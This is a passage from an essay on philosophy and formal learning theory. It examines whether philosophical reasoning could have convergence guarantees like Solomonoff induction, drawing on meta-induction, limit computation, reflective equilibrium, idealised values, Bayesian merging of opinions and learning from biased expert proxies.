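The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses these results to defend induction. Reichenbach had hoped to show that induction succeeds whenever any method does. As Schurz explains in *In Search for Optimal Methods* (2023), this failed because nobody can rule out in advance that some other method, such as clairvoyance, would do better. Schurz therefore applies induction to methods instead of events. His *meta-inductivist* bases predictions on those of all accessible methods, according to their track records. If a clairvoyant kept predicting correctly, the meta-inductivist would begin to follow them.

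The simplest version, which Schurz calls "imitate-the-best", copies whichever method has done best so far. It can make many more errors than the methods it copies. Suppose one method always predicts 1, another always predicts 0, and the meta-inductivist follows the first when they are tied. On the sequence 0101…, the method it copies is wrong every round. After 1,000 rounds, the meta-inductivist has made 1,000 errors and each method has made 500. The weighted strategy would make at most about 519 on average.

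Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, first proves mathematically that meta-induction is optimal, then points out that ordinary induction about events has had the best track record, so meta-induction recommends it. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, questions whether the justification carries over from meta-induction to ordinary induction. Sterkenburg has objected that the track record can only justify sticking with induction for now. *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* (2025) accepts the optimality proof for the sake of argument and raises further problems for the appeal to track records.

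David Wolpert, known for "no free lunch" theorems about learning, objected that Schurz's account favours a prior friendly to induction. If every sequence of bits is equally likely, all methods of prediction make the same number of errors on average. Schurz replies in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023) that meta-induction is not tied to any particular prior. The regret bound supports this reply because it holds on each sequence separately. But most sequences have no pattern, and on those the best method in the pool may do little better than chance, in which case nearly matching it is of little use.

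Sterkenburg (2019), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, argues that Schurz needs a kind of optimality that allows new methods to join the pool over time. This is the objection that matters most for philosophy, because philosophers keep inventing methods. Formal logic and surveys of people's intuitions, for example, were not available to Plato.

For log loss, a simple way to admit new methods is to reserve a weight of 1/(k(k+1)) for the k-th method to arrive, so that the weights add up to 1. Until a method arrives, its predictions count as identical to those of the mixture of the methods already present. From its arrival onward, the mixture's regret relative to the new method is at most minus the logarithm of the method's reserved weight, or about 20 bits for the thousandth method. However, the new method gets no credit for past mistakes it would have avoided, and people are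 often attracted to a new philosophical method because it would have avoided such mistakes.

Meta-induction in philosophy would also need a track record for each method, which requires some way to score past answers. We might be able to tell which method best predicted the movements of the planets, but we have no comparable record for questions about free will.

### Right in the end, without knowing when

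A much weaker guarantee would concern a single question that people return to again and again:

> For every question in a given class, the method changes its answer only finitely many times, and its last answer is right.

This *limit guarantee* doesn't bound the number of changes or how long they take, and nothing indicates which change is the last. It is stronger than near-optimality in one respect, because near-optimality can hold even when every method in the pool is always wrong. But it guarantees nothing about any particular date, whereas near-optimality bounds the losses after 100 questions.

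Dai suggests in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* that philosophy may work like a *General Turing Machine*, which Schmidhuber defines in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* as a machine that can change what it has already printed. The machine may run forever, but it solves a problem if its output eventually stops changing and is correct. Philosophers also keep changing their minds as new arguments and counterarguments appear, and they never know whether their present answer is the final one.

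A machine that can revise its answers can solve problems that no ordinary program can. For the halting problem, it prints "never halts", runs the program, and changes the answer to "halts" if the program stops. It changes its answer at most once, and the final answer is right for every program. Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold each studied this kind of computation in 1965, and Putnam described it as trial and error. Its answers are limit-computable, like M's predictions.

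Some philosophy has a similar structure. A philosopher can accept a definition until somebody finds a counterexample. Many philosophers accepted that knowledge is justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. If a counterexample is always conclusive, one change of mind is enough. But philosophers argue about whether supposed counterexamples are genuine, so the answer may change again.

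A General Turing Machine may also keep changing its output forever. Schmidhuber proves that no such machine can determine, even in the limit, which programs' outputs eventually settle. If one could, we could write a program that runs it on the program's own code. The program would keep flipping its output between 0 and 1 while the machine's current verdict is "settles", and leave its output unchanged while the verdict is "never settles". Either verdict would be wrong if it became final. So no general test can determine which ways of revising one's views will settle, though someone might still prove that a particular one does.

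Dai says that if such a machine were people's only way to solve important problems, they should try to work out how it functions and copy it or, failing that, protect it from interference. Adopting its current output would be risky because that output might still change.

### Which questions can a method settle?

The philosopher Kevin Kelly and others have developed a theory of what inquiry can settle in the limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), learning theorists take each question separately instead of looking for a universal method. They specify the possible answers and the evidence that could arrive, then work out whether some method would end up with the right answer whatever happened.

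Suppose an ornithologist wants to know whether all observed ravens will be black. One method is to answer yes after the first black raven and switch to no if a raven of another colour appears. This method always settles on the right answer eventually. But if every raven is black, the ornithologist never becomes certain of it. The encyclopedia quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science finds the right answer.

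A claim is *refutable* if, whenever it is false, some finite amount of evidence will eventually contradict it. According to a theorem in Kelly's work, a method can find the right answer in the limit exactly when each possible answer is equivalent to a finite or countable list of refutable claims joined by "or". One example is the question of whether all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black, assuming that one of these is true. No finite number of swans refutes either answer. But the first is equivalent to "at most one swan is black, or at most two are, or at most three are…", and each claim on this list is refutable. One method that works is to switch answers whenever more than 70% of the swans seen so far have the other colour.

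If we no longer assume that the swans are all one colour from some point on, no method can determine for every possible sequence whether the number of black swans is finite. An opponent can show black swans as long as the method answers "finite" and white ones as long as it answers "infinite". The method then either settles on a wrong answer or keeps changing its answer and never converges.

Philosophy could contain questions of this kind. Suppose a theory is right if good objections to it eventually run out, and wrong if new ones keep appearing forever. If any pattern of objections is possible, no way of weighing them is sure to reach the right verdict, even in the limit. Dai's picture of philosophy as an endless debate is compatible with a limit guarantee but doesn't make one likely. The guarantee would need some restriction on how the debate can go.

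Evidence may also fail to distinguish the answers at all. Clark Glymour argued that some hypotheses about how the mind is organised predict the same responses in normal and brain-damaged people, so no method is sure to find the right one from such responses. The same would apply to two moral theories that fitted every argument and intuition anyone could have.

### Limits on changes of mind

A common objection to limit guarantees is that they allow any behaviour in the short run. A philosopher could give absurd answers for a million years and still satisfy such a guarantee. Learning theorists respond by also limiting how many times a method can change its answer.

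Suppose emeralds are either all green, or green up to some date and blue afterwards. Someone who predicts green until a blue emerald appears changes their mind at most once. Someone who predicts after one green emerald that the fourth will be blue may have to switch to "all green" when the fourth is green, then switch again when a later one is blue. Minimizing changes of mind therefore rules out the strange prediction in this problem, without assuming that green is a more natural concept. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, with a different list of possible colour patterns, the same reasoning can favour the strange prediction.

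A limit on changes of mind can also show when a method has reached its final answer. If a method is guaranteed to change its answer at most five times and has already changed it five times, its current answer is final. The swan question with two possible answers has no such limit, because any run of white swans may be followed by a longer run of black ones. A long history of reversals in philosophy is therefore consistent with eventual convergence.

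Konstantin Genin and Kelly treat giving up a true view for a false one as worse than other changes of view. A method that converges to the truth has to return to any true view it abandons, so each such mistake leads to a cycle. A guarantee for philosophy could limit the number of these mistakes while still allowing many changes from one false view to another. A view's falling out of favour and returning would not be enough to show that such a mistake had occurred, because the view might have been false all along.

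### What is a philosophical method?

Near-optimality needs a pool, and a pool of predictors is easy to define, because they all turn the same bits into probabilities. Dai's model of philosophical reasoning has three parts that make it harder to describe in this way:

- People propose new ideas, arguments and counterarguments, and are more likely to think of some than others.
- They evaluate the ideas and arguments they already have.
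- Past ideas change a hidden state in them, which affects what they propose next and how they evaluate it.

For example, someone who learns that the wording of a moral dilemma affects people's judgements may come to trust all intuitions less. They may then look for different arguments and give less weight to old ones, though no single statement they make shows the whole change.

Because philosophers produce much of their own evidence, two methods starting from the same question may soon have different arguments to consider. We could give every method all the arguments that any of them produces, but this would change the methods, since a philosopher who constantly reads opponents' work may never develop the line of thought they would have followed alone. The regret bound compares losses on a single history, so it leaves out the history that would have occurred if everybody had followed another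 method from the start. Hutter's bound for decisions has the same limitation.

The hidden state causes a different problem. A program can have hidden memory too, but its description and the bits so far determine what the memory contains. To treat a philosophical method the same way, we would have to include the reasoner's starting state in the method's description. If that state takes 1,000 bits to describe, one style of reasoning corresponds to 2^1000 methods. With all of these in the pool, the limit on regret over 100 questions is about 186, more than the largest possible loss of 100. Over 10,000 questions it is about 1,860, or 0.19 per question.

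Dai uses his model to explain why machine learning may fail to capture human philosophy. A system would have few examples of people proposing important new ideas to learn from, and it could not observe the hidden state. Dai sees no reason to be confident that it would be safe, especially in the long run, to copy only the way people evaluate arguments and then search for the arguments that score best. A copy might agree with people on everything they have said so far and still converge to different answers. To prove something about the method that human philosophers use, one would first have to specify that method, and past behaviour is not enough to do so.

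### A diagonal argument for philosophy

Suppose we set these difficulties aside and consider all computable methods that assign a probability to each answer. Putnam's argument does not carry over directly. In sequence prediction an opponent can choose the next bit, but in philosophy an opponent can choose only the questions, not the true answers, such as whether we have free will.

Let p be any runnable method that is given a numbered list of questions. Question n is "Does p give 'yes' a probability below 1/2 on question n?" If p does, the right answer is yes. If it doesn't, the right answer is no, and p gave "no" a probability of at most 1/2. Either way, p loses at least one bit on every question, even if it receives the right answer to each question before the next one. A rival that runs p and checks its output has no loss.

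So no runnable method is nearly optimal against all runnable methods, even when it receives perfect feedback. The questions in this argument are about a program's output, and anyone with enough computing time could settle them, so the argument does not show that p is wrong about ethics or free will. It also does not show that people have an advantage over programs, because people face similar questions. If Anna always answers yes or no, she cannot correctly answer "Will Anna answer no to this question?", although her friends can.

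The diagonal argument also doesn't rule out near-optimality for a smaller pool. An equal mixture of 100 runnable methods is itself runnable, and its regret under log loss is at most 6.6 bits. The mixture loses at least T bits on the first T diagonal questions constructed against it. But each of the 100 methods loses at least T − 6.6 bits on the same questions, so none of them does much better than the mixture, and the rival that has no loss is outside the pool.

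If philosophy resembles a General Turing Machine, a pool of runnable methods may be too small, because it leaves out methods that reach their answers only in the limit. Adding all of these does not produce a universal method, as Sterkenburg shows for predictors. Schmidhuber gives a related proof by Hutter for probability distributions over possible outputs. Take any limit-computable distribution P and divide the outputs into larger and larger groups, with at least 2n outputs in group n. A rival distribution gives the least probable output in group n about n times its probability under P, and gives the other outputs in the group zero. The rival's total probability does not exceed 1, because the least probable of at least 2n outputs has at most 1/(2n) of the group's probability under P. The rival is also limit-computable, and its advantage over P on these outputs grows without limit, so P does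 not dominate it. A near-optimality guarantee for philosophy would therefore have to leave some methods out of the pool, even if philosophers could go on revising their answers forever.

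## What would philosophical reasoning converge to?

The finite-error, near-optimality and limit guarantees are all stated in terms of right answers, but they don't specify what makes an answer to a philosophical question right. In Solomonoff's theorem, the true source μ determines which answers are right. It exists before M makes its first prediction, stays the same whatever M predicts, and produces the bits M observes. Philosophers disagree about whether anything has a similar role in philosophy.

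### Truths that do not depend on any mind

*Realists* about a subject think its questions have answers that don't depend on what anyone thinks. *The despair of normative realism bot* describes a strong form of this view, *non-naturalism*, on which there are facts about what we ought to do beyond the facts of the natural world. Such facts would be as fixed a target for philosophical reasoning as μ is for universal induction.

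Dai thinks that any fault in the universal prior would be an objective truth, but he is less sure of moral realism. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* he writes that it is hard to do better than to identify morality with "a huge blob of computation" peculiar to human minds. This puzzles him, because rationality and morality are both about what one ought to do or think. The difference would affect a finite-error guarantee, because its bound grows with the description length of the truth. If Dai is right, the truths of decision theory may have a short description, but a description of morality would have to include a lot of human psychology.

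The main objection to realism is that we may have no way to learn moral facts. M can learn about μ because μ produces the bits. A moral fact over and above the natural world might have no effect on what anyone observes or feels, and people would then hold the same moral views whether or not those views were true. Dai raises a related puzzle about philosophy in general. He counts the development of probability and decision theory as real progress, and asks how the ability to make such progress could have helped our foraging or farming ancestors.

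In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams contrasted science with ethics by asking what would best explain agreement in each if it came about, not how much agreement there is. If scientists converged on a theory, the best explanation might be that the theory describes how things are anyway. Williams saw no coherent hope of explaining agreement in ethics that way. A worldwide moral consensus might come from trade or conquest. He allowed that members of a close-knit society can know that an act is cruel or brave, but he thought reflection might weaken their attachment to such concepts rather than confirm them.

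Williams's question also arises for Dai's example. Mathematicians can check the proof that the universal prior gives halting oracles probability zero, which is why they agree on it. But nobody has proved that this is a fault, so if people agree that it is, they may just share intuitions about induction.

### What inquiry would settle on

In 1878 the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce defined a true opinion as one that everyone who investigates is fated to agree on in the end. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, quote his demand for a method under which "the ultimate conclusion of every man shall be the same." Peirce thought metaphysicians lacked such a method. In his view, they adopted whatever seemed agreeable to reason, which made inquiry a matter of taste, and taste follows fashion. He expected convergence only from a method that lets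 something outside our thinking constrain our beliefs, as he thought science does.

Under Peirce's definition of truth, inquiry cannot settle on a falsehood. Critics object that inquiry will never recover the answers to some questions that do have answers, such as how many times Plato sneezed on his thirtieth birthday. The definition also implies that if philosophers keep changing their answer to a question forever, the question has no true answer.

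Crispin Wright's *Truth and Objectivity* (1992) defines a related idea without referring to an end of inquiry. A claim is *superassertible* if people could reach a state of information that justifies it, and it would stay justified however closely they examined that information and however much they added to it. Wright suggests that truth about what is funny, and perhaps truth in ethics, may be nothing more than superassertibility.

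If justification is coherent and people can always pool their information, a claim and its denial cannot both be superassertible. Otherwise, one body of information would permanently justify the claim and another would permanently justify its denial, so anyone who combined the two would have a justification for both, which coherence rules out. But pooling may fail if the order in which people learn things affects what they accept as a justification. Two people who learn the same two bodies of information in opposite orders may each dismiss the one they learn second, and so disagree despite having the same information.

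### What idealised people would want

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith looks for the target in people's desires. A desire for something for its own sake is neither true nor false, but Smith thinks people can criticise it, for instance for fitting badly with the person's other desires. He proposes that something is desirable for its own sake only if everyone would want it once their desires had survived all such criticism. Otherwise, what is desirable would depend on the desires each person happened to start with.

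In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) requires agreement among all possible reasoners, not just actual people. He imagines that everyone's only desire is for the world to contain as much pleasure as possible. They all agree, but there could have been people who all wanted something else, so morality would still rest on an accident.

Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, doubts both that reasons require this much agreement and that we should expect it. Smith can accommodate differences in taste by treating tastes as part of a person's circumstances, so a wine drinker can agree that someone who prefers beer has a reason to order beer. Sobel thinks this works for tastes but not for personal ideals. Some people want to dress fashionably even in a future where they no longer care how they look, while others regard clothes as a matter of taste. For full convergence,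 everyone would have to agree on which preferences are ideals and then share the ideals. Sobel also points out that if reasons require convergence, then a failure to converge would leave nobody with a reason to avoid pain.

Smith now accepts that his 1994 argument for convergence fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers called Shinger and Shcanlon, after Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's premises carefully and finds what seem to be good grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, and Shcanlon a contractualist, who judges acts by principles that people could not reasonably reject. To tell which of them reasons ideally, we would need to know whose premises deserve belief. We cannot choose the premises that lead to knowledge of what is desirable, because the convergence of ideal reasoners was supposed to establish what is desirable. In 1994 Smith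 blamed failures to converge on group-think and intellectual arrogance, but he now thinks he could not define either without assuming which conclusions ideal reasoners would reach. He still believes that all reflective agents have the same moral obligations, but tries to derive them from what it is to be an agent.

### Reflective equilibrium

Shinger and Shcanlon both use *reflective equilibrium*, which John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A person starts with moral judgements they hold after careful thought and looks for principles that explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, the person revises one of them, and continues until the principles and judgements agree. In the *narrow* version, the principles mainly tidy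 up the person's existing judgements. The *wide* version also requires the person to consider every plausible alternative and "all relevant philosophical arguments" for it. Rawls did not assume that anyone would reach such an equilibrium or that only one exists.

He did restrict the starting judgements to those that people make in good conditions, such as when they are calm and have nothing to gain. Rechnitzer and Schmidt, in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, would drop this restriction because they think the adjustment process can itself deal with distorted judgements. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath worry about people whose calm, firm judgements are terrible. Someone convinced that we must occasionally kill at random could find principles that fit this conviction and reach an equilibrium too.

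### Which idealisation?

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the view that something is valuable for a person if they would value it after a suitable idealisation, such as learning all the relevant facts. This view had been roughly Carlsmith's best guess, but he came to think that what the person would end up valuing depends on which idealisation one chooses.

In one of Carlsmith's examples, a novel with no falsehoods or logical errors regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. Does her idealised self read it? Afterwards she would think the book had shown her something important, but now she thinks of it as brainwashing. On the view Carlsmith is examining, the idealised person's attitudes make things valuable, so there is no independent truth about egoism that either of her attitudes could be closer to.

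Full information may not be enough to determine where reasoning ends up. A person who learns every fact and reads every book may end up with different values depending on the order in which they do so, and will still have to resolve conflicts between values that no fact settles. Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who recommends giving up a world of happy puppies for something no human can understand. He can't tell whether this being has seen something precious or gone wrong.

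The person could choose the idealisation, but their present views about how to reflect may conflict or be mistaken. If their idealised views choose it instead, the definition becomes circular, and many procedures pass because they produce views that endorse them. Carlsmith considers this test too easy to pass. For example, someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

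Nick Beckstead suggested balancing principles and intuitions in whatever way works in subjects where we can check the answers. Carlsmith asked why standards that lead to the truth in physics should apply where there is no independent truth to find. A reader of the essay preferred small steps, each acceptable by the standards of the one before. Carlsmith thought this a reasonable practical guide, but the reader conceded that even the simplest steps involve value judgements.

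Many idealisations may still agree in ruling out some lives, even if they don't agree on a best one. Carlsmith, for example, thinks that none of his remotely plausible idealised selves would devote their resources to eating bricks or torturing cats.

### Many endpoints, or none

Some philosophers accept that careful reasoners may reach different conclusions. On the Humean view that Sobel defends, a person's reasons come from the desires they would have after deliberating well, whatever other people would desire. Someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla has a reason to choose it, and Sobel sees nothing incoherent in the idea that all reasons are like this. The most common objection is that, on this view, a perfectly consistent person who wanted to maximise suffering would be making no mistake. Smith also objected that people arguing about what there is reason to do would be talking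 about different things. Sobel replies that they can still argue about what one particular person has reason to do.

Even one person's intuitions may allow their reasoning to reach several endpoints. Carlsmith describes a man, Giovanni, who has three intuitions: it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, it is permissible to buy such a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. Any two of these claims are consistent, but all three together are not. Giovanni would give up the third, while Peter Singer gives up the second. Which claim a person drops depends on how strongly they hold each. If those strengths keep changing with the last argument they heard, they may never settle.

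A toy model shows how starting points can matter. Suppose a person faces many conflicts between principles and judgements about cases, and resolves a share v of them in favour of principles. For the sake of consistency, they then reconsider each conflict by looking at three of their earlier verdicts, picked at random, and following the majority. The new share is

3v² − 2v³

and only 0, 1/2 and 1 stay the same under this rule. A person who starts at 0.6 moves to 0.65, 0.72, 0.80 and on towards 1. A person who starts at 0.4 moves to 0.35, 0.28, 0.20 and on towards 0. Both follow the same rule and become more and more consistent, but they approach disagreement about every conflict.

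If the new share is instead v/2 + 0.3, each revision halves the distance between any two people, and everyone approaches 0.6. If it is 1 − v, because the person always overcorrects, anyone who doesn't start at exactly 1/2 alternates forever between two values. By a theorem of Stefan Banach, if each revision in a model like this one shrinks the distance between any two starting points by at least some fixed proportion, there is exactly one equilibrium and everyone approaches it. Nobody has shown that philosophers revise their views this way. In a computer model from Baumgaertner and Lassiter's *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023), communities had great difficulty converging on a few equilibria even though each member reached one.

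### When opinions merge

For people who revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, which supports the usual defence of M against worries about the choice of machine, gives a precise condition under which starting points stop mattering. Let P and Q be two people's probabilities for an infinite sequence of observations. P is *absolutely continuous* with respect to Q if P gives probability zero to everything that Q gives probability zero. The theorem then says:

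> If P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q and both people keep updating on the same observations, then with P-probability 1 the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any future event tends to zero.

If two people give positive probability to exactly the same events, both are certain that their opinions will merge.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives a proof based on the ratio between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the observations so far. Under Q, the ratio's expected next value always equals its present value. A non-negative quantity with this property converges with probability 1. Absolute continuity ensures that, with P-probability 1, the limit is finite and above zero. Further observations can then eventually hardly change the ratio, which is possible only if P and Q give nearly the same probabilities to what comes next.

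QuantEcon illustrates merging with a coin of unknown bias. At first a sceptic gives heads a probability of 0.11 and an optimist gives it 0.89. After 600 tosses of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, their probabilities for the next toss differ by only about 0.01. But their probabilities for some other future events, such as the long-run share of heads falling in a particular range, still differ by as much as 0.23. The largest difference shrinks roughly as 5.85/√n, where n is the number of tosses, so it reaches 0.01 only after about 340,000 tosses.

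Sterkenburg derives the reliability of Bayesian mixtures from the same theorem, taking P to be the true source and Q to be the mixture. Dominance guarantees that the theorem's condition holds. Merging with the true source means converging to the truth, whereas merging between two people means only that they come to agree.

### When they don't

Suppose Ben is certain that a coin is fair, while Anna gives equal probability to a fair coin and to an endless run of zeros. Ben gives the endless run probability zero, so the condition fails in one direction. After ten zeros, Anna is 99.9% sure that only zeros will follow, but Ben still gives another zero a probability of 1/2. The Nielsen and Stewart theorem that Neth used against computable approximations covers cases like this. As long as Ben can update on any observation Anna can, she must give a probability of 1/2 to full merging and 1/2 to a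 move towards maximal disagreement, while Ben is certain that they will merge.

Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality does not require absolute continuity, since there is no privileged set of probabilities that everyone else's should comply with. They discuss John Earman's suggestion that decisions about what to give probability zero help define a scientific community. If schools of philosophy are similar, the theorem might explain agreement within a school without giving any reason to expect it between schools.

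The theorem also requires shared evidence, but philosophers read different books and think of different arguments. Even when they hear the same argument, they may disagree about what it establishes. In *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, Huttegger (2015) extends the theorem to one way of learning from uncertain information, but Nielsen and Stewart note that he also identifies cases where disagreement persists.

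Two people can continue to disagree even when they see the same evidence and give positive probability to all the same possibilities. Suppose Clara and Dan each give a probability of 1/2 to the existence of a self that persists through a person's life. They read the same reports from experienced meditators, some of whom conclude that this self is real and others that it is an illusion. Meditation might clarify the mind, so that seven reports in ten are right, or mislead it, so that seven in ten are wrong. Clara thinks it 90% likely that meditation clarifies the mind, and Dan thinks it 90% likely that it misleads. The table shows how their probabilities change as reports that the self is an illusion increasingly outnumber reports that it is real.

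| Lead of "illusion" over "real" reports | Clara's probability that the self is real | Dan's probability that the self is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

By the time the lead is ten, only two explanations are still likely: either the self is an illusion and meditation clarifies, or the self is real and meditation misleads. Both give each further report the same probability, so more reports can't change the odds between them. Clara's odds stay at nine to one in favour of the first and Dan's at nine to one in favour of the second. If Clara had been certain from the start that meditation clarifies, and Dan that it misleads, they would have approached certainty in opposite answers about the self.

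Clara and Dan both obey the rules of probability, and they predict equally well because at every stage they give the same probability to the next report. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem covers only questions that the evidence eventually settles, so it applies to the reports but not to the self. Nielsen and Stewart give an example with the same structure, in which two people both start with a probability of 1/2 and, after a single coin toss, move to 0.1 and 0.9.

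### Which guarantee could each target support?

Mind-independent truths could in principle support all three forms of guarantee, since they would be the same whatever method people used. For a finite-error guarantee, they would also need a short enough description. But all three require some connection between these truths and people's evidence. If the question about the self has a mind-independent answer, Clara or Dan is closer to it, but they will not find out which of them it is, however many reports they collect.

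If the target is whatever answer inquiry would settle on, a limit guarantee suits it best. Any answer that inquiry as a whole settles on is right by definition, so one would only have to prove that inquiry settles. To give a guarantee for one philosopher's method, one would have to prove that the method settles on the same answer as inquiry as a whole. Unlike μ, this target may depend on the methods people use to pursue it.

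A finite-error guarantee may be impossible even if inquiry settles every question. The digits of Chaitin's Ω, the halting probability, illustrate this. A machine that may revise its answers eventually gets each digit right, since it can run all programs and add to its estimate whenever one halts. Yet M never learns to predict the digits, even when it sees the earlier ones. So if the final answers to philosophical questions resembled these digits, a limit guarantee could hold while the total error of a method like M grew without bound.

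An idealised person's verdicts are a definite target once the person and the idealisation process are specified, provided the process ends. If a program could carry out the process, a finite-error guarantee would make sense, with k no larger than the program's length. As when M competes with a philosopher, the bound is useful only if a short program is enough, which here requires the person's idealised values to follow a simple pattern. Near-optimality would also make sense, with each method's loss measured against the same verdicts. Either guarantee would cover only the chosen idealisation, so it could not help the altruist decide whether to read the novel.

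If each starting point has its own endpoint, a limit guarantee can establish only that a person's views eventually stop changing and are right by that person's final standards. Shinger and Shcanlon could both have such a guarantee and still disagree forever. People whose views never settle cannot have this guarantee, but they could have a near-optimality guarantee, which does not require views to settle. The loss for each answer would then have to depend on the standards they hold when they give it, and they might later reject those standards.

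## Why does the absence of a ground-truth sequence break the proof?

Suppose philosophers agreed on what makes an answer right, for example by choosing one idealised person whose verdicts count. The right answers would then exist, but philosophers still wouldn't see them. M has a *ground-truth sequence*, a stream of right answers that people can use to score its predictions, because each bit appears after M has given it a probability. Most philosophical questions have no such stream. Without one, some steps of the proof still hold and others fail.

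### Where the proof uses the answers

Dominance means that a mixture of methods for answering a series of yes-or-no questions gives the list of right answers at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any one of those methods gives it. This follows from addition alone, so it holds even if nobody ever learns which list is right.

Reweighting is the first step that uses observed answers. In the form Sterkenburg gives, each observed answer changes a method's weight according to the probability the method gave that answer. If nobody observes the answers, the weights keep their initial values.

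The proof of the regret bound gets from dominance to a limit on total loss by splitting the probability of the whole list of right answers into a probability for each answer, given the earlier ones. Somebody who hasn't seen the earlier answers can't use these conditional probabilities and has to use the mixture's original probability for each answer. The product of those can be far smaller than the probability of the whole list, so the bound no longer follows.

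Scoring also involves the right answers, but nobody has to know them. A philosopher who is wrong about insects has a loss even if nobody can calculate it. However, we can't compare methods by their losses.

The reliability proof also takes an expectation under the true source μ, so it assumes that μ generates both the observations and the right answers. If they have different sources, the theorem still holds, but only for the source of the observations.

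Sterkenburg mentions another reading of the theorem that doesn't assume any source is the true one. Each method in the pool assigns probability 1 to the mixture's predictions converging to its own. A utilitarian and a contractualist could then both be certain that a shared mixture would converge to their own view. But each is certain only because they expect the observed answers to support them, and in ethics we don't observe the answers.

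### Two methods and a hundred questions

A small example shows how much this costs. Two methods start with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. On every question, the favoured method gives the right answer a probability of 0.2, and the other method gives it 0.8. At first the mixture gives the right answer a probability of

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26

so its regret relative to the better method on the first question is log₂(0.8/0.26), or about 1.62 bits.

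If the right answer then arrives, the better method's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. After n answers, the mixture's regret is −log₂(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25ⁿ), which approaches log₂10, or about 3.32 bits, and never exceeds it. Without feedback, the mixture gives every right answer a probability of 0.26, and its regret grows by about 1.62 bits each time.

| Questions answered | Better method's weight, with feedback | Regret with feedback | Regret without feedback |
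|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.62 bits | 1.62 bits |
| 2 | 0.64 | 2.68 bits | 3.24 bits |
| 3 | 0.88 | 3.13 bits | 4.86 bits |
| 5 | 0.99 | 3.31 bits | 8.11 bits |
| 100 | above 0.99 | 3.32 bits | 162 bits |

Dominance still limits the regret on any single question to 3.32 bits, but the limit now applies to each question separately, so over 100 questions it allows 332 bits. Feedback would keep the total within 3.32 bits by letting the mixture correct its bad starting weights. Without it, those weights add to the regret on every question, and the mixture does worse than somebody who always answers 1/2.

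Better starting weights would help in this example, but no choice of weights solves the general problem. Suppose the methods always disagree, with one giving "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the other giving it 0.2, and that either "yes" is right every time or "no" is. A forecaster who gets no feedback can't tell which, so the safest choice is to give "yes" a probability of 1/2 every time. This has a regret of log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68 bits, on every question, and any other choice has a higher regret in one of the two cases. So no forecaster without feedback can guarantee a regret below about 68 bits after 100 questions, whereas with feedback an equal mixture of the two methods never has a regret above one bit.

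### Learning from a proxy

Philosophers do get some feedback, such as other people's intuitions, expert verdicts and objections from colleagues. These are *proxies*, signals that people use in place of the right answers. Whether a proxy can repair the proof depends on the kind of errors it contains.

Suppose an expert gives a verdict on each question and is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the question and of her other errors. A method that is always right will disagree with her on 30% of questions, and a method that is wrong on a share e of questions will disagree with her on a share 0.3 + 0.4e. A method with a 10% error rate therefore disagrees with her 34% of the time, and one with a 30% error rate disagrees 42% of the time. The two methods' error rates differ by 20 percentage points and their disagreement rates by only 8, but the better method still disagrees with her less often.

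In the example with two methods, perfect feedback puts the better method ahead after two answers. If the expert's verdicts replace the answers and the mixture allows for her error rate, the better method moves ahead once her correct verdicts outnumber her mistakes by five, which takes 12.5 verdicts on average. The better method's weight then tends to 1, so this kind of noise delays learning but doesn't prevent it.

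If the expert's error rate is ε, telling two methods apart takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many verdicts as it would right answers. That is about 6 times as many at an error rate of 30% and 100 times at 45%. At 50%, no number of verdicts is enough. People who don't know the error rate can still rank the methods correctly in the long run if they know it is below one half and the same on every question. If it might be above one half, they can't, because a good method judged by a misleading expert looks like a bad method judged by a reliable one. Clara and Dan had this problem with their reports from meditators.

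### When the proxy is wrong in a pattern

Averaging doesn't help when the errors follow a pattern. Suppose insects do have moral standing, and experts answer 1,000 moral questions, 100 of which are about insects. They answer the other 900 correctly but always dismiss insects. One method gets all 1,000 questions right, and another makes the same errors as the experts. A mixture of methods is updated on the experts' verdicts, under the assumption that 10% of them are wrong at random.

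This is exactly the experts' overall error rate, but the mixture still ends up wrongly favouring the prejudiced method, because it treats the experts' errors as independent when they aren't. Each insect question multiplies the odds in favour of that method by 0.9/0.1, or 9, so 100 of them multiply the odds by about 10^95.

Solomonoff's theorem still applies here, but only to predicting the experts' verdicts. Suppose a program needs 500 bits to describe the right answers and another 100 to describe where the experts go wrong. M will then make at most about 600 wrong guesses about what the experts will say, however many questions they answer. After that, it predicts both their right and wrong answers. More data improves its predictions of the experts without correcting for their bias.

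We could add a hypothesis on which insects matter and the experts have a blind spot. This would keep the mixture's probability for a false view from approaching 1. But the new hypothesis predicts the same verdicts as its rival, so the probability the mixture assigns to insects mattering would depend entirely on its starting weights. Only information from a source that doesn't share the experts' blind spot could change that.

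### How much feedback is enough?

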